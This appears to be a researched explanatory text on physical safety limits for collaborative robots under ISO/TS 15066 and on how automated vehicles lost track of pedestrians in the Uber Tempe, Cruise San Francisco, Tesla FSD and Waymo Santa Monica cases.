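An installation must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. Contact with an edge or corner usually reaches the pressure limit first. A broad or padded surface may put little pressure on the skin but can still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. To check an installation, an engineer has the robot strike a fixed instrument that measures force and pressure and contains a spring chosen to match the body part. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the limits date from ISO/TS 15066, and the 2025 revision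 of ISO 10218 adopted them unchanged.

### How fast a robot may hit a hand or a chest

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, ISO treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the tissue. It compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is at its highest. The energy in the spring then equals the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

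½mv² = F² / 2k

Here v is the relative speed before contact, F is the peak force and k is the stiffness of the tissue. The combined mass m is m<sub>R</sub>m<sub>H</sub> / (m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>), where m<sub>R</sub> and m<sub>H</sub> are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision. If F is the force limit, the maximum relative speed is

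v<sub>max</sub> = F / √(mk)

ISO's original derivation of the formula assumes that the robot and the person stay together after the impact. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula doesn't need this assumption, because the force peaks before the robot and the person could separate.

ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as its whole payload plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with a 5 kg load and 20 kg of moving parts counts as 15 kg. The values for the human body in the next table are ISO's, as listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

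| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit for a brief impact, F | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness, k | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Combined mass with a 15 kg robot, m | 0.58 kg | 10.9 kg |
| Maximum speed if the body part can recoil | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Maximum speed if it cannot | 0.26 m/s | 0.46 m/s |

The robot is allowed to hit a free hand two and a half times as fast as a chest, even though the force limit is the same for both and the hand is three times as stiff. This is because the hand is so light that the robot easily pushes it aside, while the chest has much of the body's weight behind it.

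A hand trapped against a table cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as infinitely heavy, which makes the combined mass 15 kg and cuts the maximum speed for a hand to 0.26 metres per second. The maximum speed for a chest changes much less because a chest hardly recoils even when it is free to move. After the first peak in force, the robot must also keep its steady push on the hand below 140 N.

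These limits apply to the relative speed of the robot and the person, so the robot can't ensure they are met by controlling its own speed. Someone who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second exceeds the chest limit.

In the model, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger found in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2007) that no contact detection is fast enough to soften a fast, rigid impact, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough when it touches someone. Stopping on contact mainly prevents the robot from continuing to push, as the Unimate kept pushing against the die-casting operator's chest in 1984.

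### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from a pain study at the University of Mainz. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A machine pressed a small plunger with rounded edges against 29 places on the body, from the forehead to the calf, until the volunteer felt the pressure turn into pain. Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain by 35 N and another tenth felt none until at least 102 N.

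According to DGUV, each limit is the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers would feel some pain at the limit. The limits are still defensible if the aim is to prevent injury, since 12,047 measurements caused only 16 minor bruises.

The force limits used in the worked example have a weaker basis. DGUV's researchers derived them from 180 publications, aiming to prevent minor injury rather than pain. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call these limits preliminary and set out to replace them. They tested 112 volunteers of working age at 28 places on the body, using a plunger for clamping and a weighted pendulum for impacts. The pendulum struck a little faster each time until the volunteer said it hurt.

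For brief impacts, many of the study's proposed limits are far below ISO's, such as 110 N instead of 280 N on the breastbone and 200 N instead of 440 N on the thigh. A few are higher, including 390 N instead of 280 N on the pad of the forefinger. Under the 110 N limit, the robot in the example could hit a chest at only 0.21 metres per second. This speed is a rough indication because it combines a new limit with an old stiffness value, which Fraunhofer IFF, the German institute that ran the study, warns gives incorrect results.

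The current limits aren't necessarily dangerous. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first causes pain. If pain starts at 110 N, that would be about 330 N, which is above the current limit of 280 N. Because limits based on pain make robots slow, they suggest discussing whether future standards should allow slightly more force than first causes pain. In *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, DGUV expects the next revision to take the new measurements into account.

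The force that causes pain also depends on the shape and size of the part of the robot that makes contact. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, struck 37 young men on the upper arm and thigh. Their results for the upper arm suggest a limit of 272 N for a broad cylinder but only 168 N for a wedge. Behrens and colleagues had found 115 N, with the arm strapped in place. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, tested 11 men and found that a medium-sized plunger needed more force to cause pain than either a smaller or a larger one. They can't yet explain this result. A single force limit for each body region is therefore a rough approximation.

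None of these studies tested children or anyone over 67, and they left out people with relevant illnesses. Age made little difference among the Mainz volunteers, but Lucas and colleagues cite several studies in which older people felt pain at lower pressures. Muttray and colleagues warn that their results do not readily apply to sick people.

Even so, researchers have applied the limits to other groups. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, a robot arm came within 10 to 50 cm of the front edge of the participants' desks. The researchers calculated a collision force of about 31 N and compared it with the 65 N limit for the face. Staying below half the limit was sensible because the limit was based on other people's bodies.

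### Robots in crash tests

In *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, Haddadin and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied serious injury by having DLR's lightweight arm strike a dummy at the German automobile club's crash-test centre. They calculated the Head Injury Criterion, which car makers use to estimate injury from the head's acceleration. They then tested other robots on a simplified dummy head. They concluded that, by the car industry's measures, a robot of any mass moving not much faster than 2 metres per second is not dangerous to a head that is free to move.

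DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) explains that once a robot is heavy enough, adding mass no longer makes impact injuries worse, and their severity depends only on speed. Likewise, in the spring model, increasing the robot's effective mass from 15 to 40 kg lowers the maximum speed for a free hand only from 1.35 to 1.33 metres per second.

ISO's limit for contact with a free forehead allows the 15 kg robot only 0.18 metres per second, so 2 metres per second cannot be assumed safe. The car industry designed its injury measures for much faster impacts, and a robot can score well on them and still cause pain or break a bone. DLR itself considers them unsuitable for robots and regards clamping as the injury to concentrate on with larger machines.

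### Knives, walls and heavy loads

A robot arm that pushes gently can still cut someone if it holds a blade. A 2 cm length of blade 0.1 mm wide has an area of 0.02 cm², so a push of only 4 N, about the weight of a 400-gram object, produces 200 N/cm². That reaches the clamping limit for the back of the hand, and the limit was not meant for blades, since the Mainz plunger had rounded edges. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* whether a force-limited robot with a knife is acceptable. On these figures it is not, unless something covers the blade or keeps people away from it.

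For a forehead against a wall, the model gives a maximum speed of 0.09 metres per second, which is too slow for most work. DGUV's guide instead tells designers to rule out contact with the head, for example by limiting the space in which the arm can move. But the guide also says people can be expected to lean over the work or pick up falling parts. The robot can't tell a head from a hand, so this protection depends on the designer foreseeing every likely posture.

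A heavy load has little effect on the robot's maximum speed for contact with a free hand, but at an effective mass of 40 kg, the maximum for a trapped hand falls from 0.26 to 0.16 metres per second. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for force limiting. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO's formula often overestimates a robot's effective mass, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but underestimates it in some postures, which could make the speed limit unsafe.

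Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose control software that makes the arm respond to contact as if it were lighter. In their simulations, this let the arm move faster while staying within the limits. On a real robot, the software would have very little time to act before the force on a hand reached its peak.

### Injuries on record

Accident records are a poor guide to how well force limiting works. The US census that Layne searched has no code for the safeguard a robot used, so nobody can calculate an injury rate for force-limited robots from it. The best-documented injuries near these force levels are those of the volunteers, including the Mainz bruises and two cases of reddened skin in the trial by Han and colleagues.

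In July 2022 a chess-playing robot arm at a tournament in Moscow gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. He had reached for the board before the robot finished its move. The accident shows how seriously clamping can injure a child, whose fingers are smaller than any the researchers tested. It is unclear whether the arm had force limits, so the accident is not evidence that such limits fail.

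### Choosing between distance and force

| | Speed and separation monitoring | Power and force limiting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast when people are far away, zero when they are close | Slow all the time |
| Payload | Can be heavy, but needs a longer stopping distance | Usually light and rounded |
| Sensing | Must measure the distance to anything that approaches | Need not detect people before contact |
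| Typical failure | Someone is hidden or approaches too quickly | A sharp edge, a trapped body part or contact with the head |

Force limiting works well when people and robots handle small, rounded parts at the same bench, because a robot that stopped whenever someone came near would hardly move. It also saves the cost and floor space of sensors. Distance monitoring is better for heavy or sharp loads and for cells that people enter only occasionally.

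An integrator can also combine distance monitoring with force limiting. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that switch from the first to the second as a person approaches. The robot in the earlier separation example had to stand still when someone was 0.36 metres away. With force limiting, a 15 kg robot could continue at 0.26 metres per second if its parts were blunt and it could not reach anyone's head. But a combined system keeps contact tolerable only in its slow mode, so if the distance sensor misses someone, the robot may hit them at full speed.

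### Could a vehicle be soft enough?

The same calculation shows how difficult it would be to apply pain limits to vehicles. For the lower leg of a standing adult, ISO gives an effective mass of 75 kg, a stiffness of 60,000 N/m and a limit of 260 N for a brief impact. A rigid 50 kg delivery robot would reach that limit if it hit the leg at 0.19 metres per second, and a 1,500 kg car would reach it at 0.13, both far below walking pace.

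A soft front reduces the force of contact by spreading the impact over a longer distance. If it behaves like a spring, it must compress by about mv²/F to keep the force within the limit F. The delivery robot would need 26 cm of soft material at 1.5 metres per second, which is practical, but the car would need about 22 metres at 20 mph.

Cars therefore have to meet a much weaker standard, that the pedestrian survives. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (Brian Tefft, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2013) analysed 422 pedestrians struck by cars and light trucks in the United States between 1994 and 1998. The average risk of death was 10% at an impact speed of 24 mph, 50% at 41 mph and 90% at 55 mph. A 70-year-old had about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit 12 mph faster. These figures come from older vehicles and leave out children under 15, but they support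 driving slowly where people walk.

Some designers have tried to soften the vehicle too. In 2022 the American company Nuro unveiled a driverless delivery vehicle with an external airbag at the front. ISO is drafting contact limits for moving machinery in general, but the draft covers the body only up to the shoulders, so it would not help to assess a head hitting a windscreen. A soft front also can't control what happens after the first impact, when the pedestrian may hit the road or end up under the wheels.

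## How the Uber and Cruise cars lost track of pedestrians

No practical bumper makes a car at street speed harmless to a pedestrian, so a driverless car has to avoid hitting people. Its sensors must detect a person, and its software must keep track of them until the danger has passed. The records that investigators obtained from the cars in two United States crashes show, almost second by second, how software can detect a pedestrian and then lose track of her.

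### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, just before 10 p.m. Streetlights lit the road. She was walking from the median on the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching in the right-hand lane at 44 mph. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The NTSB lists how the software labelled her from then on and where it expected her to go.

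| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left-hand lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left-hand lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left-hand lane |
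| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

Until the last moment, the software wrongly predicted the path of the pedestrian, who was walking across the lanes. When it had just changed her label or had labeled her "other", it treated her as standing still. Otherwise, it predicted that she would travel along the left-hand lane in the same direction as the car.

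At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her on the right. This might have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

### How a new label erases a speed

A tracker needs at least two positions to calculate a speed. Suppose a lidar scans ten times a second, and a person 6 metres to one side of the car's path walks towards the path at 1.5 metres per second. After two scans, the software changes her label from vehicle to bicycle.

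| Time | Distance from the car's path | Label | Speed if the software keeps her history | Speed if it discards her history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 6.00 m | Vehicle | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.1 s | 5.85 m | Vehicle | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 5.70 m | Bicycle | 1.5 m/s | Unknown |
| 0.3 s | 5.55 m | Bicycle | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

At 0.2 seconds, software that has kept the pedestrian's earlier positions can calculate that she will reach the car's path in 3.8 seconds. If it has discarded them, it has only one position and cannot determine whether she is moving.

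The software can calculate a speed again one scan later, but the result is much less reliable. If each position may be wrong by up to 5 cm, the distance between two positions may be wrong by up to 10 cm. Over a tenth of a second, that is an error of up to 1 metre per second, so the software could measure a true speed of 1.5 metres per second as anything from 0.5 to 2.5. Over a full second, the same 10 cm changes the result by only 0.1 metres per second. After each new label, the software therefore needs about a second to measure speed reliably again, and in Tempe the labels rarely lasted that long.

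A steady label would not have been enough to correct the prediction, though. When Herzberg remained a "vehicle" or a "bicycle" for more than one reading, the software used her history again, but it still predicted that she would follow the lane because it gave more weight to the goal that came with the label than to her sideways movement.

### The rules for braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the point where it hit Herzberg. Uber's emergency rule then withheld braking for one second. After that, the car still could not avoid the collision with the braking it was permitted to use, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

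The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the car would have slowed from that moment under different braking rules, ignoring the short time brakes take to respond.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| One-second wait, then an alert (what happened) | 39 mph |
| No wait, but Uber's limits at the time | 35 mph |
| No wait, and braking may build up four times as fast | 23 mph |
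| As hard as the car could brake on that road | Close to zero |

On these figures, the one-second wait made only a small difference, although it has become the best-known detail of the crash. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more. After the crash, the company removed the wait, raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed and let the car brake to soften a collision. In Tefft's figures, the average risk of death is about 10% at 23 mph and nearly half at 39 mph. An earlier prediction would have helped most, because four seconds before the impact the car was about 80 metres away, nearly twice the distance it needed to stop within its ordinary limits.

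The wait came from a reasonable fear of false alarms. Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Unpredictable braking would make such crashes more likely, though these numbers don't show that it caused them.

Uber later told the NTSB that removing the wait had not increased false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about a car travelling at 45 mph. A stronger objection to the original rule is that the system relied on the operator to handle emergencies but gave no warning when the wait began. The alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.

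### The braking system that Uber switched off

The test car was a Volvo XC90, which came from the factory with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system disabled this braking whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands.

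Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which is optimistic for a dark street, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The Volvo system would therefore probably have saved Herzberg or at least reduced her injuries. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the conflicting commands so that both systems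 could run together.

Uber also replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, notes that this version contained other changes besides the repairs to tracking and braking. The replay is therefore fair evidence that the new software could handle this situation, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. Uber's developers also already knew the scenario, which makes a test easier to pass.

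### The operator and the company

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator failed to watch the road and the automated system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it, including five of the last six seconds. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

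The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to deal with their complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona contributed by not overseeing testing sufficiently.

The operator could have stopped the car, so calling her the probable cause is defensible. But the NTSB also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, so Uber was relying on a weak safeguard. Uber knew something about the problem, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018. In late 2017 it also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed a distracted driver.

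The criminal case concerned only the conduct of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

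### Too little knowledge of people, or too much trust in it

The Tempe crash can be read as a failure to model people. The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing there. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators often met people crossing between junctions and trained for such encounters. Uber's staff therefore knew about a behaviour that its software did not account for. The Volvo simulation also supports this reading, since the factory system is designed to recognise pedestrians.

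On the other reading, the car relied too much on a bad model. The sensors repeatedly recorded Herzberg's position as she moved steadily towards the car's lane. A simple tracker without object categories could have extended her path and predicted a collision. Uber's software instead gave an uncertain label priority over her measured movement, first by discarding the measurements and then by assigning her a goal that contradicted them.

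The second reading explains the timeline better, but it doesn't show that a car can do without assumptions about people. A car that braked for everything moving towards its lane would brake for every pedestrian who walked up to the kerb and waited, which is the sort of false alarm that worried Uber. The company's new software combined the two approaches by keeping the history of relabelled objects and treating crossing away from a crosswalk as something pedestrians might do.

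### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

More than five years later, a driverless Cruise taxi with no passengers hit a woman it had first detected 38 seconds earlier. Cruise (2024) published an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent and an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined the two into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their light turned green, with the taxi in the right-hand lane. The woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal, 7.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi's software correctly identified her as a pedestrian and predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in that lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph.

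The pedestrian left the Cruise car's lane in time, as predicted. Koopman still objects to the car's acceleration, because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a faster car has less time to react to surprises. In this case, she unexpectedly stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The paths that the software predicted for her and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision. But it checked other road users' paths only for collisions with the taxi, not with each other. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. It carried her on its bonnet and roof, then threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi's software, which had tracked her reliably until then, began to lose her within a second of the first impact. It last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her.

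### Could the taxi have stopped?

Cruise wrote in its summary of the findings that the taxi "unavoidably struck her". Exponent more cautiously concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. It calculated that the taxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid hitting her. She landed in its lane at that same moment, about 6.5 metres ahead.

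Koopman uses the same figure to argue that the taxi had time to avoid her. This is true only if the software responded the instant she landed. If it had taken another 0.2 seconds and then braked hard, at 9 metres per second squared, the taxi would still have hit her, but at about 12 mph instead of nearly 19.

Exponent's conclusion is harder to defend for a car that reacts to a collision in the next lane. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the deadline for braking, which is ample time for a computer to react but probably not for a person. Exponent estimates that drivers need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, followed by more than a second of braking. A car with the faster reactions that its makers advertise may therefore have been able to avoid the crash, even if most human drivers could not.

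Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to keep tracking a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman replies that calling an event unlikely does nothing to prevent the next one. Slowing down after someone is hit in the next lane is a sensible precaution wherever the person ends up, so the software did not have to predict exactly where she would land.

### Braking for occupied space

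By the time the taxi braked, it was no longer reliably tracking the pedestrian. The software had detected an unknown object and registered that something occupied the space ahead. These detections triggered steering and braking commands 0.25 seconds before the impact, when the taxi was travelling at 19.1 mph. It had slowed to 18.6 mph when it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.8 seconds after first contact.

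Koopman counts this reaction among the things that went right. It shows the value of class-agnostic avoidance, which means avoiding occupied space whatever is in it, because the software did not have to classify the object as a person before reacting. But the reaction came half a second after she landed in the lane, so it barely reduced the speed at impact.

### A safe state that dragged her 20 feet

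The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on where the car was hit, which it inferred from the positions of tracked objects just before contact. By then the woman was so close to the car that the lidars supplying those positions could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact. It treated this as less severe than a frontal impact, so it ordered the taxi to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

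The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. Without that error, the software might have let the taxi stay where it had stopped, even after misclassifying the impact.

Pulling over was meant to bring the taxi to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least dangerous option. Leaving the traffic lane makes another vehicle less likely to hit a stopped car, and Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's taxis for blocking streets may also have influenced the design. But with someone under the wheels, moving out of traffic was much more dangerous than staying still.

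The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the taxi's left side the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body was resisting the taxi's movement, which made a wheel spin, and the software registered the spinning. About two seconds later, it attributed the difference between the wheels' speeds to a fault in the taxi, so it stopped the taxi. Koopman estimates from Cruise's records that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

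### The recall and the end of Cruise

The woman survived with severe injuries. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023). Cruise said that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was after the impact, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) with which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation. The recall addressed what the car did after a collision, so it would have prevented the dragging. It did not require the software to anticipate that one road user might hit another, or to keep track of someone who had been hit.

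California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had failed to disclose the pull-over at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met with officials the day after the crash. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video that showed it, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention it aloud. The firm found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone, but Cruise had hired the firm, and it interviewed no one from the regulators.

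The chief executive and other senior managers left, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce. By January 2025 it had stopped doing business. Koopman thinks Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging did more to shut down its service than the crash itself.

### What was missing under the taxi

The Cruise crash seems at first to be a good argument against relying on recognition. The software classified the woman correctly for more than half a minute but lost her when she was in the most danger. The check that finally triggered the brakes did not depend on recognising her as a person. A car that braked only for recognised pedestrians might have hit her without slowing.

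A driver who has just run over someone knows that the person must still be close by, probably under the car, even if they are out of sight. The software in the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian could not make this inference. It had recently tracked a pedestrian, then registered an impact and a spinning wheel, but it diagnosed a fault in the car.

Exponent's analysis complicates this second argument because it found that the unstable label did not affect the decision to pull over. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person, but it got the pedestrian's position wrong. A better classifier would not have helped unless it also located her correctly. A tracker built on the assumption that objects do not vanish on impact could have kept the taxi still without identifying what it had hit.

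When a car is unsure where an object is, how cautious it should be still depends on what the object might be. Pulling over is a reasonable risk if the object might be a cardboard box, but the car should wait if it might be a person. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, published in 2024, notes that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

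## People hidden by glare, darkness or parked cars

In Tempe and San Francisco, the cars' sensors detected the pedestrian well before the impact, and the mistakes came later, in the software. Sensors can also fail to detect a person at all. Glare, fog or darkness can leave a sensor without a usable signal even when nothing blocks its view, or the person may be behind something solid, such as a parked van. A better classifier doesn't help in either case, because it receives no usable data about the person.

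If low sun blinds a camera, a radar beside it may still detect the person. But if a van hides a child, it blocks the view of every sensor on the car, so the car protects the child mainly by driving slowly enough to stop once the child appears.

### What cameras, radar and lidar miss

| Sensor | What it measures | When it may lose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the sun, streetlamps and headlights | In low sun, darkness, fog or dust, or when the lens is dirty |
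| Radar | Echoes of its own radio waves | When the person stands next to a large metal object with a much stronger echo |
| Lidar | Reflections of its own laser pulses | When fog, dust or spray scatters the pulses, or dark clothing absorbs them |

Radar and lidar work in the dark because they supply their own signal. Radar also gets through most fog and dust, but it gives only a rough outline, and a human body reflects much less of its signal than a car does. Only cameras detect colour, which helps the software tell whether a school bus is flashing its red lights. Many robotaxis therefore carry all three.

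### Glare without a warning

A light curtain stops the machine whenever it loses its signal, whether a hand has blocked the beam or the emitter has failed. A camera system can't stop the car whenever it detects no pedestrian, because that is the normal result on an empty road. Glare from the sun can produce the same result when someone is there, so the software needs a separate check on whether the image is good enough to rely on.

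NHTSA is investigating how well this check works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a human watches the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras are working poorly and warn the driver.

NHTSA's investigation into Tesla FSD in low visibility began in October 2024 with four crashes and about 2.4 million cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that one of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA dates that crash to 28 November 2023. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*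 reports that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened the engineering analysis and gives the agency's reasons for it. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A pedestrian in the same glare would probably be even harder to detect, because a person is much smaller than a vehicle.

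Tesla began developing an update to the check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has also said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA wrote in March that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

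Nine crashes are too few to show how often the check fails, and the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged.

In July 2026, NHTSA demanded much more detail in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a reply due by 12 August. It asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long the system takes to notice an obscured road and alert the driver. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Finally, it asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone.

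False alarms are an issue here, as they were at Uber. NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. A check that raises an alarm whenever the sun is low would irritate drivers, but a less sensitive one may give no warning before a crash.

The same sun can dazzle the driver, who is the last safeguard. Someone driving without FSD usually notices the glare and can slow down, but someone supervising FSD may be paying less attention. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. It also quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed this would have little reason to take over in fog.

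### Braking tests in the dark

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility largely leaves out ordinary darkness because headlights may be enough, but research on automatic emergency braking suggests they are only a partial solution. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, compared the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but Cicchino found no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

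Reflective clothing helps drivers see pedestrians, but it can make some cars worse at avoiding them. In night tests that the IIHS published in January 2025, three 2023 models drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda performed worse when the dummy wore reflective strips or a reflective jacket. In some runs the two cars didn't slow down at all.

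A classifier trained mainly on people in ordinary clothes may not connect a few bright bands in the dark with a human body. If so, road workers and others who wear reflective clothing for safety may get less protection from these cars than they expect. The Subaru's braking system relies on a pair of cameras without a forward radar, so its success suggests that the problem lies in particular systems and not in cameras generally. The tests don't directly apply to robotaxis with lidar, which doesn't need headlights.

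### A child between two cars

At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash using footage from a school security camera and the car's cameras.

The car had dropped off a passenger outside the school, turned a corner and was driving north at 17 mph with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the road, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

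She had come from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width when it hit her. If it had arrived a fraction of a second later, she would probably have been out of its way.

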